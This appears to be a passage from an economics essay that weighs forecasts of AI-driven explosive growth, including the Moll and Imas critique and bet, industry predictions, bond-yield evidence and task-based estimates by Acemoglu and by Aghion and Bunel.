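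Rapid growth led by machines that build machines does not appear to have begun, and these measurements are stronger evidence of that than the national growth rate. High profits at chip companies should have raised capital's share in electronics even without automation, but the share did not rise.

### Why a sudden change would give little warning

Fast growth could also come by a different route, in which AI first automates research. Trammell and Korinek point out that, under this theory, the usual economic indicators would give little advance warning. Research employs few people and accounts for little of output, so it could change completely without much effect on GDP until its discoveries reached the rest of the economy.

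Rapid growth in AI's work can have little effect on total growth until a few years before total growth becomes very fast. Suppose AI does work worth 0.1 percent of output, the value of that work triples every year, and the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Total growth over the next five years is 2.2, 2.6, 3.7, 6.9 and 15.8 percent. The third-year rate is still lower than the United States' growth rate in the third quarter of 2026. The example assumes that the value of AI's work adds directly to the rest of output, and bottlenecks would make the rise slower.

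Economists should therefore expect ordinary growth today whether an acceleration of this kind is five or fifty years away. But ordinary growth is evidence against a gradual acceleration that is already far along. On the hyperbolic path with c = 1.2, growth passes 10 percent 50 years before output reaches infinity, so anyone watching GDP would have decades of warning. The data also become more informative over time, because each year of ordinary growth rules out the forecasts that predicted faster growth by then.

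### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Because the data fit such different futures, forecasts depend heavily on judgement. Moll and Imas collected several from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, expects annual growth could reach 30 percent or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as 100 percent growth a year, although two doublings over the decade would need only 15 percent a year.

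| Forecast | Annual growth | Output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 2.6–4 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 times |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas interpret it | 100% | 1,024 times |

Earth has room for the economy to grow roughly a hundredfold. An economy that doubled every year would pass that limit in less than seven years, unless it came to use far less land and energy per unit of output. This limit is not a problem for the lower forecasts. People at AI companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid growth, and knowing about AI is not enough to predict how quickly hospitals or builders will use it.

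Moll and Imas think that all five of their assumptions must hold for growth to reach double digits. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, there would be a 17 percent chance that all five hold. Double-digit growth does not strictly need the assumption of explosive progress from automated research, and the chance that the other four hold would be 24 percent. But the assumptions are not really independent, because AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. This makes it more likely that they all hold.

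They suggest that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, and that some may be swayed by wishful thinking or by the elegance of growth theory. They also stress that the uncertainty is enormous and call their 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline, not a forecast.

Moll and Imas have nevertheless bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet tests only the highest growth forecasts. Moll and Imas would still win if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, more than twice their baseline.

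According to Windfall Trust, the spending plans of AI companies fit a model in which productivity booms may arrive around 2029 and 2030 and average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent. Bond yields give little sign that investors expect anything faster. In the standard saving equation, each extra percentage point of expected growth usually raises the real interest rate by at least one point. If investors expected ten years of 10 percent growth, real yields should therefore be above 10 percent, but in October ten-year US government bonds yielded about 2.8 percent after inflation. Bond investors could be wrong, or could see fast growth as possible but unlikely.

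### Forecasts that treat AI as a tool

Other economists expect much smaller effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of work, and that this will cut the cost of that work by about 14 percent. Multiplying these two figures gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7 percent over the decade.

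Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula but read the evidence differently on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves. Their middle estimate is about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. They also estimate a range of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by assuming that AI will raise productivity as much as electricity and earlier information technology did.

Both estimates describe AI that makes existing work cheaper. Trammell and Korinek note that the estimates focus on production and leave out the automation of research. The estimates also rely on evidence from AI systems of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less on their own than current agents. They therefore differ on how useful AI is as a tool, and neither tests what would happen if AI could replace workers entirely.

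Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations have to change before they can make full use of it. They compare AI to electricity. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned the buildings and the way people worked in them.

Organisations would slow growth more if AI had to work inside existing ones. A hospital that adopts AI has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A new company made up mostly of AI agents could avoid some of this work and take customers from slower rivals. It would still need permits, suppliers and customers' trust, so competition is likely to shorten the delays most in software and least in medicine and construction.

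### The next decade and the eventual regime

These disagreements are mostly about the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas explicitly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and they accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek consider rapid growth likely at some point, since rising wages should eventually make full automation profitable, but they do not say when. A baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth until 2040 is compatible with explosive growth later in the century.

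Forecasts of when AI could do everything vary widely. In 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AI would match people at any intellectual task in 2033. Even if that date is right, robots, factories and power plants would still have to be built afterwards, so the bet on growth through 2033 could be safe.

Trammell and Korinek also suggest estimating the date from how much data AI needs to learn a skill. AI still needs far more than people do, perhaps ten thousand times as much, but the amount has been halving roughly every year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 13 years. They warn against extrapolating from the share of today's tasks that machines can do, because people keep creating new and often more complex tasks. But new tasks would not protect human work for ever, because machines with every human ability could do those too.

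Evidence about the next decade is of little use for predicting whether AI will eventually replace labour and sustain rapid growth. Slow adoption, scarce electricity or a failed investment boom could keep growth at 4 percent until 2040 even if machines could eventually do without people. Growth could also be rapid for a few years and then slow down, if AI automates office work quickly but is then held back by physical work, limited resources or a shortage of new ideas.
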